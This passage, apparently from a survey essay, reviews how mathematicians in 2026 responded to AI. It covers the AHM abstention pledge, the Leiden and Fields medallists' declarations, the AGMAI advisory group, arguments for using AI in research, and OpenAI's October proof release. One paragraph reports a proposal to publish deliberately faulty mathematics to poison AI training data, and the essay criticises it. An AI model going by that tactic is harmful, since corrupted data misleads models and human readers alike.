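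Support for abstainers can turn into hostility towards everyone else. Harris reported in Silicon Reckoner that, according to a speaker at a conference in Utah in August, at least five of the younger participants thought colleagues who worked with AI companies deserved to be shamed. Harris said he could never bring himself to shame people. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes total opposition as a position that would shame any such colleague. Weinreich doesn't ask for this, although he predicts that mathematicians will soon not want their names associated with AI. Chu comes closer in her first post, where she mentions ostracism and how unions punish strike-breakers. The AHM doesn't ask members to shame anyone in either the pledge or its statement of purpose.

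### The moratorium and total opposition

Weinreich's position differs from the association's, but the two are easy to confuse. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives his essay as an example of total opposition and mentions the AHM in the next sentence. The table compares what the pledge requires with what the two essays recommend.

| | All AHM members | AI-free caucus | Chu | Weinreich |
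|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with AI companies | Ruled out | Ruled out | Opposed | Opposed |
| Publishing AI-generated mathematics | Ruled out | Ruled out | Opposed | Opposed |
| Asking a model to prove a new theorem | Allowed | Ruled out | Opposed until the profession agrees on norms | Opposed |
| Learning known mathematics from a model | Allowed | Allowed outside research | A grey area | Opposed |

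Chu's moratorium covers only requests for new theorems, and she wants it to last until mathematicians agree on how to use AI. She says she has used models over the past year and found them fun and helpful for learning. One of her reasons is that a person with a model can overtake somebody who has been working on the same problem by hand. She isn't sure she can explain why this is worse than losing to a faster human, but thinks people should avoid it for now.

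She also supports a global pause in AI development, and her list of ways to pressure the companies includes deliberately publishing faulty mathematics to spoil their training data. Faulty work would mislead human readers too, and publishing it contradicts her own plea not to "pollute the commons" with careless AI-generated work.

Chu concedes that people could lie about using AI, that other countries might ignore a ban and that her plan is unlikely to succeed. She wants to widen the range of positions that mathematicians take seriously, and she doesn't think an action's difficulty determines whether it is right or wrong. Weinreich is more hopeful. He thinks mathematicians can change the incentives because they run their own departments and journals, and he wants grants, prizes and conferences for what he calls "natural mathematics". He allows for different degrees of abstention, which he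 calls being "AI vegetarian" or "AI vegan".

By September, Chu was also arguing for separate journals for machine-made mathematics and against negotiating with the companies. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes her warning against "ceding the independence and autonomy of our research community". The essay agrees with her that mathematicians' power lies in their control of refereeing and hiring, but favours using that power to reach an agreement with the companies.

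## The case for setting terms with AI companies

Many mathematicians share much of the AHM's alarm but would rather set terms for AI companies than refuse to deal with them. A working group published the Leiden Declaration in June 2026, 25 Fields medallists published their own declaration in September, and the nine members of AGMAI now advise the companies directly. An AHM member can sign either declaration without breaking the pledge, but can't sit on AGMAI.

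### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

Sixteen people who met at the Leiden conference spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. They included the number theorist Michael Harris and the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, who described the drafting to Scientific American as "a long, arduous process". The working group sees five threats:

- Models produce plausible arguments that people struggle to tell from correct proofs, and referees can't keep up. Formal verification helps only if somebody has translated the statement faithfully.
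- Models often fail to cite the people whose ideas they combine. Companies also trained many of them by exploiting licences that nobody wrote with AI in mind, or by violating copyright.
- Universities and funders may begin to reward AI use for its own sake. This would hurt researchers who can't get the best models, and those who don't want to use tools from companies whose values they reject.
- Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often with no paper that others could evaluate. The public then hears too much about the model and too little about the earlier human work.
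- Mathematicians may lose control over what they study, if problems attract attention mainly because a model can solve them. Universities that are short of money may also push researchers into partnerships on the company's terms.

Much of this could have come from the AHM. The working group also argues from complicity, warning that mathematicians who do nothing may end up supporting technology for warfare and mass surveillance. But it gives a reason other than advertising for the industry's interest in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a company can generate and check huge numbers of problems and train its models on the outcomes. The companies hope this will make the models better at reasoning in general. If so, they would have a motive to work on mathematics even if nobody outside the field heard about their theorems, and mathematicians could not remove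 that motive by refusing to give them publicity.

Under the recommendations, each paper should have a section listing the AI models, proof assistants and other software its authors used. Authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the argument and for the citations, and they should not give a model credit. Because models are bad at attribution, anyone who uses one should make an extra effort to find the sources that made the result possible, and should say so in the paper if they can't find them.

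These rules allow some things that the pledge forbids. A mathematician could have a model draft part of a paper, check every line and disclose what the model did. That would satisfy the working group, but an AHM member couldn't publish the paper. But an ordinary AHM member who gets a proof from a chatbot and rewrites it can keep the pledge without telling readers about the chatbot, which the working group would want disclosed. The Leiden rules are more useful than the pledge to readers who mainly want to know where a proof came from.

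The working group wants publicly funded computing and public laboratories for automated mathematics that are "administratively and financially independent from industry". It also wants professional bodies to help mathematicians who negotiate with companies get legal representation. So it expects collaboration to continue, but it asks mathematicians to enter only partnerships that respect the declaration's values, and to withdraw from harmful work if necessary. It says companies should let employees and contributors speak openly about company policy.

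The working group leaves the decision about using AI to each mathematician. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who endorsed the declaration, said in remarks published by the University of Edinburgh that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. He works much as the AHM's AI-free caucus does, but the declaration contains no request that others do the same.

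More than 130 people had signed the declaration by the time of publication, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. Nine days later there were over 2,100, according to Harris (2026) in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. He added that the work of getting people to respect the principles was only beginning. The working group cannot enforce them, and by September Martin Hairer was complaining that companies were still releasing major results on their own websites, with very poor scholarship.

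### What the Fields medallists object to

The 25 medallists wrote their text in about a week. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regretted that they had no time to consult colleagues, as the Leiden group had done, but he thought the matter was too urgent to wait.

The medallists object mainly to companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark. In the past, solving a famous problem almost always required new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until they could teach them to students. A solution was therefore good evidence that people understood something new. If a model produces the solution and the company moves straight to the next problem, the solution is much weaker evidence of new understanding. The medallists fear that companies producing "true/false" answers faster and faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas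 develop.

The medallists also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to write the argument up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. They argue that an idea from a model never becomes "fully alive" unless willing mathematicians develop it and connect it to the rest of the subject. The medallists don't go as far as calling for refusal, but an AHM member could use this point to argue for it, because if the companies depend on willing mathematicians, unwilling ones can withhold their help.

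They call on mathematicians, companies and society to address the issues urgently, but propose almost nothing specific. They accept that AI could speed up real understanding, and they expect the profession to adapt "in several ways", but they name none. They don't ask companies to stop attempting open problems, delay announcements or share their models, and they don't ask mathematicians to stop helping. According to Hairer, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the text by 22 September. Its vagueness probably made it easier for them to do so, and for 25 people to agree on it within a week.

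| | AHM pledge | Leiden Declaration | Fields medallists' declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Members, by their own promise | Nobody formally; it advises mathematicians, institutions, governments and companies | Nobody |
| What it forbids | Working with AI companies and publishing AI-generated mathematical text | Nothing outright; it asks for disclosure, attribution and human responsibility | Nothing |
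| AI use in research | Allowed, except for caucus members | Allowed, with disclosure | Allowed |
| Who has signed | 1,008 members by 21 October | At least 2,616 people; the International Mathematical Union endorsed it | 25 Fields medallists, then nearly 8,000 others by 22 September |

The totals are a poor guide to which position mathematicians prefer, because people who sign the medallists' declaration can still work for OpenAI, while those who join the AHM have to give something up.

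### How AGMAI works

AGMAI grew out of OpenAI's proposal for an external advisory board. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the group's nine members: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Gowers, Hairer and Witten are Fields medallists, but only Hairer was among the 25 who first signed the medallists' declaration. Tillmann is a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union and wrote the union's endorsement of the Leiden Declaration.

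There is a fairly good case that the group is independent. OpenAI did not contact all nine members, and the Institute for Advanced Study provides the group's legal, technical and communications support. The group publishes its recommendations and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly.

Still, OpenAI's approach started the process, and the group's first task was a problem OpenAI had created. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI залучила незалежну групу математиків для оцінки результатів ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge, some mathematicians, including one AGMAI member, were confused by how the group came about. AGMAI can criticise companies freely but has no power over their decisions.

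### What AGMAI told the companies

AGMAI wrote that "a clear plurality" of respondents to its survey supported its advice of 29 September, though a plurality may not be a majority.

AGMAI wants a mathematician who fully understands a result to publish and explain it in the usual way. Most of the advice is about proofs that nobody understands yet. Before releasing one, an AI company should search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if its model found the same ideas independently. It should also have a model rewrite the proof as a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and without strange terminology. AGMAI accepts that current models may do this badly, but says companies must do their best and not leave the job to mathematicians.

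Companies should then deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, and formalise the proofs as far as possible. AGMAI also wants them to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. A company that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. The number of failures is particularly useful because outsiders can't work it out from the successes, and a hundred solutions from 120 attempts would mean something very different from a hundred out of 10,000.

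AGMAI proposes that companies also pay for the work of understanding the proofs, but that existing non-profit institutions decide who gets the money. The Leiden group instead prefers laboratories with no financial ties to industry. AGMAI's proposal would spare mathematicians unpaid work on a company's output, though someone persuaded by the argument from complicity might not want the money even through an intermediary.

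### Hairer's reasons for joining

Hairer gave his reasons for joining on 22 September, before AGMAI had published any advice. Companies were releasing important results with poor scholarship and little attempt at explanation. He argued that mathematicians could hardly complain about this if they refused to tell the companies how to do better when asked, even if the request was insincere. He rejected what he called the "ostrich" approach of refusing on principle to talk to the companies. Turning OpenAI down would also have let it portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". He had just signed a declaration calling on the companies to help address the problem, so he thought it would be hypocritical to back out of a chance to talk to them.

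He acknowledged that nine people can't represent a profession with such varied and strongly held opinions, that the companies are free to ignore them, and that whatever they advise will upset a large part of the community.

These reasons rest on an assumption, shared by many people outside AGMAI, that AI-generated results will appear whether or not mathematicians cooperate. OpenAI already has the models, the computers and the staff. If outsiders can't prevent the results, they may still be able to influence whether a proof comes with proper citations and a readable explanation, so somebody who cares about mathematics should try. AGMAI's advice reflects this reasoning, because AGMAI disapproves of the companies' testing but still tells them how to release what they find.

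The assumption seems right in the short term, at least for OpenAI. But advising the company privately may not be the best way to influence it. The Leiden group published its recommendations without waiting for an invitation, and so did the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Woit suggested in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that anyone who gets a result from AI agents should describe exactly how, much as experimental scientists describe their apparatus. AGMAI asked for much the same about three weeks later. Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, doubted that the companies wanted advice at all, because they could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards.

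A better argument for AGMAI is that a company may find it harder to ignore advisers it has publicly agreed to consult. But the agreement could also help the company if people assume that the advisers approve of whatever it does next. A commenter on Woit's post doubted both approaches, arguing that a boycott by every academic would barely affect the companies' revenue and that the companies wouldn't follow mathematicians' rules either.

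### Tao's position

Terence Tao has supported both declarations but is not a member of AGMAI. He was optimistic about AI in mathematics for years. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that by September Tao had mixed feelings about his "infamous advertisement" for OpenAI and thought companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society. He does not reject the technology. Math Scholar quoted him as saying that mathematicians "don't have to passively accept changes" from outside, and he wants them to reconsider together what it means to be a mathematician.

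Tao's blog has carried texts from several sides of the dispute. He published AGMAI's founding announcement there, and later the AHM's statement against the October release, with a note that the AHM's text had been "converted using AI" from another file format. The pledge doesn't forbid this, since a press statement isn't a mathematical text. At the end of October, Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, publicised a report by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, whose priorities include independent verification and access to AI. Sharing these texts doesn't mean he agrees with all of them.

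Tao's past collaboration with AI companies made him ineligible to sign an open letter about the danger that AI poses to humanity. Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, sent the letter to its president on 16 September. Green (2026) announced it on Tao's blog in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. Tao is also a Fellow and supported the letter. The organisers presumably thought the warning would be more convincing from people without ties to the companies, since Green wrote that many people dismiss such warnings as company hype. This is a practical argument for the AHM's rule against working with AI companies, because mathematicians who follow it can criticise the companies without anyone suspecting a conflict of interest.

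### Did OpenAI ignore its advisers?

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the "central premise" of its advice. AGMAI did open with the request that the AHM describes, asking the companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". AGMAI complained that other scientists can't use these models, so it might object less if OpenAI gave everyone access, but the AHM would presumably still object.

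The AHM is less convincing when it calls this request the central premise. The rest of AGMAI's advice is for companies that already have results, and its first principle is that they should release significant ones responsibly and "as soon as possible". By that standard OpenAI was right to publish quickly.

The dates also weaken the accusation. OpenAI had announced more than 100 solutions on 21 September, eight days before AGMAI asked companies to stop testing such problems on internal models. Publishing those results in October didn't break the request. OpenAI may well have ignored it by continuing the tests after 29 September, but the release alone doesn't show that.

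OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the company had been consulting AGMAI "to develop best practices" and had drawn on its recommendations. That is a weaker claim than saying AGMAI approved the release, but someone who hadn't read the recommendations could easily have assumed that the advisers were satisfied.

The AHM could have made a stronger complaint about how OpenAI published the files. The company put them in its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although AGMAI had asked for one that no AI company controls. OpenAI more or less admitted this when it said it was still looking for a community-hosted alternative that met the guidelines. Its papers also fell short on citations and readability, and *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) announced that volunteers, including the Leiden co-author Johannes Schmitt, have begun revising them.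 But OpenAI did follow part of AGMAI's advice by publishing formal proofs in Lean and details of the research.

Neither OpenAI nor AGMAI appears to have replied publicly to the AHM's accusation. Two weeks before the release, Hairer wrote that it would be "very naïve" to think the companies wouldn't try to spin whatever the group said.

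## The case for using AI in research

Other mathematicians think that researchers should use AI models, or at least that they have no good reason to abstain. Some of them are as critical of AI companies as the AHM's members are, and they rarely address the AHM by name. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answers the Fields medallists. *Math after AI* (2026), published on Windows on Theory in August, argues against "total opposition", the position Weinreich defends. Proofs and Prompts also published "A somewhat optimistic view of AI in mathematics" on 10 September and "Protesting the protests" on 11 September, both before the AHM's announcement.

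The closest thing to a direct reply came from András Juhász of Oxford on 24 October. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he objected to recent petitions and statements as a group and deliberately did not single out any author.

### Solving problems people want solved

Juhász says he fears for his job too, but he thinks many of his colleagues conflate that fear with separate questions about what mathematical research is for and why people should learn mathematics. He believes research should enlarge public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether people, AI models or both make the discoveries. He thinks mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but he sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working. He adds that people developed large parts of pure mathematics because they found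 it beautiful, and many of the results later proved useful.

Chu, by contrast, thinks the public gets little from most new theorems. Both views could be right, because even if most theorems never become useful, nobody knows in advance which ones will.

AI models have solved several well-known open problems. Howlett reported that the Jacobian counterexample came right after ChatGPT had solved two other such problems. OpenAI's models have produced proofs as well as counterexamples. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Allison that people can argue about how useful the models are, but can't deny that the models produce real, new mathematics.

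These successes can't show how much anyone has learned from the solutions. They are also a poor guide to how well models perform on work that doesn't start from a well-known problem, such as finding the right definitions for a new theory.

A commenter on Harris's newsletter Silicon Reckoner argued more bluntly for solving problems. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture in the early 2000s settled the first of the Millennium problems, and the commenter asked whether mathematicians would really prefer that he had failed and that a large community had kept working on the conjecture for decades. The commenter added that mathematicians who want to keep a community going by stopping its problems from being solved should be honest with funding agencies about it. Someone replied that it was "brutally reductive" to say that mathematicians exist to solve problems, and asked for what or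 whom they were supposed to solve them.

The Perelman objection does not apply well to the pledge, which lets ordinary members ask a model to prove anything they like. It is stronger against Chu's moratorium and against the AHM's complaint that mathematicians had not asked for the results in the October release. Many mathematicians had spent years trying to solve famous problems, so it is odd to suggest that nobody wanted the answers, though they may dislike how OpenAI went about finding them.

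A member could give the better answer that people learn by attempting problems they can't solve. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. The theorem says that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a cube, and likewise for all higher powers. He started with cubes and looked at the differences between consecutive ones. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are 6 and 6. He worked out by experiment that the same process applied to nth powers always ends in a constant, n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). He never proved the theorem, but he learned a lot.

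However, Euler had proved the case of cubes over 200 years earlier. Gowers didn't know this, so the existing proof did him no harm. Students can still attempt problems that a model has solved, as long as they don't look up the answer. Professional researchers have less freedom, because journal editors expect them to know what others have proved and rarely want a second proof unless it brings something new.

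Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist in Geneva, takes a position between the two sides in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026). He says it would be absurd to deny that AI will help with problems that have direct and urgent applications, but he doubts that the rest of mathematics needs a rapid proliferation of AI-generated proofs. This is close to Chu's comparison of some mathematicians to doctors and most to artists, though Duminil-Copin accepts more readily than Chu that the models are good. He says they are far better than he is at many mathematical tasks, and that he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs.

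Marcus Zibrowius of Düsseldorf thinks the critics idealise how mathematicians behaved before AI. In *Disgusted by AI?*, Zibrowius (2026) calls it a "feel-good fairy-tale" that the profession mainly cared about common understanding, personal growth and beauty. Explaining a proof might earn a compliment, he says, but mathematicians collectively valued the first proof of a new theorem most. On this account, AI companies have taken the existing culture to an extreme rather than hijacked it. He has a point about how the profession hands out rewards, but AHM members can agree and still want to change this, which may be one reason they have a working group on hiring.

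Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, says that mathematicians should welcome an insightful new idea from a model and take pride in it as an achievement of their whole community. He found support for this in the Navier–Stokes affair, because Buckmaster gave so much credit to the ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Chu would probably agree that the models depend on human work, since this is why she objects to companies training them on mathematicians' papers. If the community did much of the work behind a result, its members have reason both to be proud of it and to complain that nobody asked permission to use their work.

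Nguyen predicts that the Fields medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding and even as a valid proof. They came to accept symbolic calculation and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups, takes up thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and he doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw. A member could reply that somebody understood each part of the classification when they wrote it, while nobody understands an AI-generated proof until mathematicians interpret it.

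### Finding mistakes in papers

The Silicon Reckoner reader who appears to work at Google, called Tony by another commenter, gave a different reason to use the models. Tony says almost every paper of appreciable length contains serious mistakes, not just typos. Tony researches using AI to check proofs written in ordinary language, and says the models have caught many errors in Tony's own work. Tony suggests that young abstainers might become more accommodating once they see how common mistakes are, and offered trial refereeing to people without a ChatGPT subscription.

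"Almost every" is the estimate of one person who develops this technology, but few mathematicians would deny that published papers contain errors. The reply under the post quoted Chu, who had asked whether a "culture of folklore" was more worrying than "a scientific field that depends on AI companies for peer review and publication". Mathematicians use "folklore" for things that specialists know but nobody has properly written down, which can include the fact that a published proof is wrong. The person replying also trusted mathematicians to correct themselves, and thought that the right kind of mistake can be a valuable source of insight.

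Tony called Chu's question a false dichotomy. He said universities could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This would take only a handful of graphics processors, which many universities already have. Tony also distinguished between mistakes people make while thinking, which can be instructive, and mistakes that stay in the published literature. The other commenter objected that somebody still has to train these models, by a process that "at the very least borders on copyright infringement", and would have to continue collecting new papers to keep them up to date.

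Tony's argument about mistakes is the stronger one. An error can lead to a new idea only if somebody notices it, and a model that points out the error makes noticing it more likely. Open-weight models also resolve much of Chu's worry about dependence, because a company can't withdraw a model or raise its price once a university has a copy. They don't resolve her objection to how companies got their training data.

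Another commenter on Silicon Reckoner described a preprint that went from journal to journal for four years before somebody showed it to several models, which all found the same serious but fixable mistake. The commenter proposed an experimental journal that would use models to help referee papers within a month. Mathematicians would have an incentive to look for errors the journal had missed, so they would soon learn how reliable the models were. Someone objected in reply that this would increase dependence on commercial providers.

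The commenter admitted to relying on anecdotes and wanted an objective assessment of how well models referee. A model might break a false argument into many small steps, each with a flaw that looks easy to repair, even though the repairs are incompatible. A human referee or another model could miss this.

The pledge allows much of what Tony recommends. An ordinary member refereeing a paper may ask a model to look for mistakes, check what it finds and then write the report without it. The caucus promise probably rules out asking a model to check one's own new proof, since this is part of doing research. All referees also have reason to be careful because a submitted paper may be unpublished and confidential. In September, Claudia Alfes, Thomas Nikolaus and Andreas Thom, three mathematicians in Germany, published nine principles for using AI. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus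 and Thom, 2026) says mathematicians should protect unpublished research by default. An open-weight model on the referee's own computer would protect a paper's confidentiality better than a commercial chatbot.

### Literature, computation and unfamiliar fields

Mathematicians recommend AI for many uses less dramatic than solving a famous problem. In *Mathematics and the LLM*, a letter for the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society, Marco Gualtieri (2026) describes large language models as a way to hold a Socratic dialogue with the entire mathematical literature. Gualtieri, who is at Toronto, also expects them to spare mathematicians much of the irritation of programming when testing an idea by computer. He hopes they will help people overcome the extreme specialisation that has built up since the early 20th century.

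Gualtieri calls the AI companies' stance towards universities and other institutions "predatory" and thinks they want to privatise all scientific inquiry. He shares much of the AHM's political analysis but draws a different conclusion about using AI. The pledge's two compulsory promises don't stop anyone from opposing the companies while using AI in research. A mathematician could refuse to work for OpenAI and write every paper without AI, but still use a model to find out what people in another field already know.

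Najib Idrissi, an associate professor in Paris, gives one of the more detailed accounts of everyday use in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026). He asks models to find references, explain unfamiliar mathematics, write code, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs. They have helped him return to years of notes on ideas he had marked as interesting but put off. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find errors in it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive because the models' errors aren't independent.

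Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but forbid it to prove "Theorem A". This is a better objection to the common compromise of using AI for routine steps and saving the main idea for a person than it is to the AHM's rules, under which ordinary members may ask a model for both proofs and caucus members for neither. He also says he is extremely concerned about the technology's environmental, economic and political consequences, so he accepts part of the argument from complicity but still uses the models.

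In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for proving theorems, formalising them, writing software and proofreading. He thinks arguing over whether AI is good or bad misses the point. An AHM member might find this too quick, since Baker lists benefits to the user and the AHM is largely worried about the effects on everyone else. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) find AI "thrilling" for the growth of mathematical knowledge but ask whether human mathematicians will still have a role. They also disclosed that they had used ChatGPT to improve their wording. An AHM member who did the same with a research paper might well break the pledge's promise about text.

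Supervisors who allow AI tend to want a record of its use. In *How to welcome LLM use into student research mentorship* (2026), Joshua Siktar, a visiting professor at Texas A&M University, tells research students to document everything, including which model and version they used, so that they can easily disclose it when they submit a paper or dissertation. He thinks supervisors are responsible for setting guidelines, although he accepts that these are highly subjective and will vary between fields. Most of his advice is about combining the models with a student's own "offline" thinking.

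Manuel Rivera of Purdue University is more cautious in *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026). He agrees that models can bring up results from areas a mathematician doesn't know, and that these sometimes lead to unexpected solutions. But models also give unreliable references, so a student may use somebody's idea without knowing whose it is, which he calls a form of "unconscious plagiarism". He requires his students to disclose their use of AI. Like the AHM, he warns that any shortcut past confusion and dead ends will deprive them of something essential.

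Windows on Theory asks whether an AI-free paper could cite results that others obtained with AI, a practical problem for people who want to keep AI out of mathematics altogether. Forbidding such citations would make authors ignore a growing part of the literature, but allowing them would leave the paper resting partly on AI. The AHM avoids the problem because its promises cover what members do themselves. It is harder for Weinreich, who wants departments to give AI-free papers extra weight and would need to say which papers qualify.

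### Access for people outside rich departments

A model trained on the literature could be more useful to a mathematician in a small department, who may have nobody to ask about a neighbouring field, than to a doctoral student at a leading university, who can usually find an expert down the corridor. Messerschmidt's success with Claude in Johannesburg is an encouraging example, but one case isn't enough to show that the gap between departments is closing.

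The AHM anticipated this argument. Its founders told anyone who expects corporate AI to "level the playing field" to "look around, talk to your colleagues, and think again". That is a weak answer, but members could give a better one. AI companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves, as AGMAI has complained, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars in computing. If ordinary research comes to need such spending, a few companies and very rich universities will pull further ahead of everyone else.

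Cheaper models could still narrow the gap for ordinary papers. OpenAI's ten results from the summer cost about $2,000 in computing, which many research budgets could cover, though it is a large sum for a student or a poor department. Open-weight models would help too, but Tony claimed only that many universities already have the processors to run them. One of Alfes and colleagues' principles is that access to AI must not make existing inequalities worse. They evidently think it could, and that mathematicians will have to act to prevent it.

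### Leaving the rules to other people

Alfes and colleagues argue that AI is already part of mathematical research and that blanket bans won't stop this permanently but may push its use out of sight or into other research communities. They therefore want mathematicians to shape the change together, with rules that they can revise as they learn more. One of their principles is that mathematicians may not delegate everything to AI models.

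A commenter on Silicon Reckoner gave an example of how AI use could become hidden. A supervisor might discuss a student's problem with a model and then suggest a direction for the project, and the student might not know that AI was involved. If an association with AI makes a paper look less valuable, the student has little reason to ask and the supervisor has little reason to tell, and people who disclose their use would suffer most. This is a serious problem for any ban that others can't check. The AHM reduces it by making the research promise voluntary, since people who want to use AI can stay out of the caucus.

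Chu answers claims of inevitability by saying that using a technology "is always a choice". She is right about individuals, since no mathematician has to use AI companies' products even if those companies keep producing theorems. But Alfes and colleagues are making a claim about the whole profession, which depends on how many mathematicians will decline to use AI.

People who refuse to use AI can still take part in decisions about it. AHM members are drafting policies for journals and departments, and most of their rules would also affect AI users. People who never use the models may misjudge what the models can do, but this is less of a risk for the AHM than for a group of total abstainers, because about a third of its members haven't promised to give up AI in research.

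Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, goes much further than the others in welcoming AI models. Michael Freedman, a Fields medallist at Harvard and the AI company Logical Intelligence, told his colleagues in November to "lean in". He said they should learn everything they can about a problem from the models, then push the models until they get stuck. In his view, a problem that a model solves by itself wasn't hard enough. He thinks people should leave the loose ends to AI and concentrate on the largest questions.

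He admits that this is risky, because someone can work on a very hard problem for years with nothing to show for it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir once told him that he gave up on P versus NP, a question about which problems computers can solve quickly, when he realised that he couldn't tell working on it from doing nothing.

Freedman's remedy is a shared workspace where mathematicians agree to let the models train on everything they type. The models would pass a promising idea on to anyone who could use it and credit the person who thought of it. The models could also report how useful somebody's ideas had been, perhaps as a score for a job application or a tenure decision. Mathematicians would have to accept that others might finish their work before they do.

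AHM members could hardly take part if a commercial company ran the workspace, because they would be knowingly supplying it with mathematical knowledge. Even without the pledge, they would have good reason to object, because whoever controlled the models would also control a record of unpublished ideas and a measure that universities used in hiring. Freedman wants mathematicians to take an active part in the new technology, but this plan could leave them with less say over their profession than they have now.

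## Does mathematics done with AI leave people understanding less?

People who say AI threatens mathematical understanding may mean that readers learn little from AI-generated proofs, that mathematicians who rely on AI lose their skills or never gain them, or that the field as a whole understands less even as it proves more. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a badly written proof teaches its readers little even if they never use AI, and a student can become dependent on a model that explains everything well.

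### What OpenAI published in October

The October release is a good test of whether people can learn from AI-generated proofs because it is large and varied. According to *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Nature, the release covers fields including abstract algebra, mathematical physics, quantum algorithms and differential geometry. Some of the problems were more than a century old.

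OpenAI's repository groups the manuscripts into families of related results. Constantin reported 722 manuscripts the day after publication in *OpenAI maths release* (2026). By 18 October the catalogue listed 719, according to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026). OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by then, which probably explains the difference. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer calculated most of the percentages below in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

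| | October release |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 722 at first, 719 later |
| Families of results | 372 |
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Average computing per result | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| Problems solved in full, according to OpenAI | 63% of the 372 |
| Problems solved only in special cases | 27% of the 372 |
| Results with a complete proof in Lean | 42% of the 372 |
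| Counterexamples | 78 (21%) |
| Results published with prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning | 10 |

The 63% comes to about 234 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of those it attempted. If partial solutions count, the rate is about 9%. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" but point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The earlier problems may have been easier, so the model hasn't necessarily got worse. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, far below the several million dollars OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

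The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained the day after the release that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate. The repository gives the number of attempted problems, which largely resolves that complaint. *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) also asked whether the model wrote each proof in one go or kept revising it with help from Lean. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but this doesn't settle the question because an agent can make many attempts after one prompt. Readers who want to know how the model found an idea can consult only the ten summaries.

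About 216 of the 372 families had no complete Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain mistakes. Even for the others, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 more. Leech and colleagues consider this number of errors normal for research at this level. The true number may be higher, since four days is very little time to read several hundred papers.

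Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London supported publishing the proofs before people had checked or understood them. According to 王, he thought it a waste of resources for people to keep working on a theorem that a model had already proved. This is a good reason to publish quickly, but it doesn't help anyone trying to learn from the papers.

### What readers found in the files

Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, judges the release by the standards mathematicians apply to each other. Someone who proves a theorem must explain what they did, including which steps needed new ideas and which were well known. If an earlier author explained an important idea badly, the new author should explain it better. A journal will send back a paper that doesn't meet these standards, and a conference will reject it.

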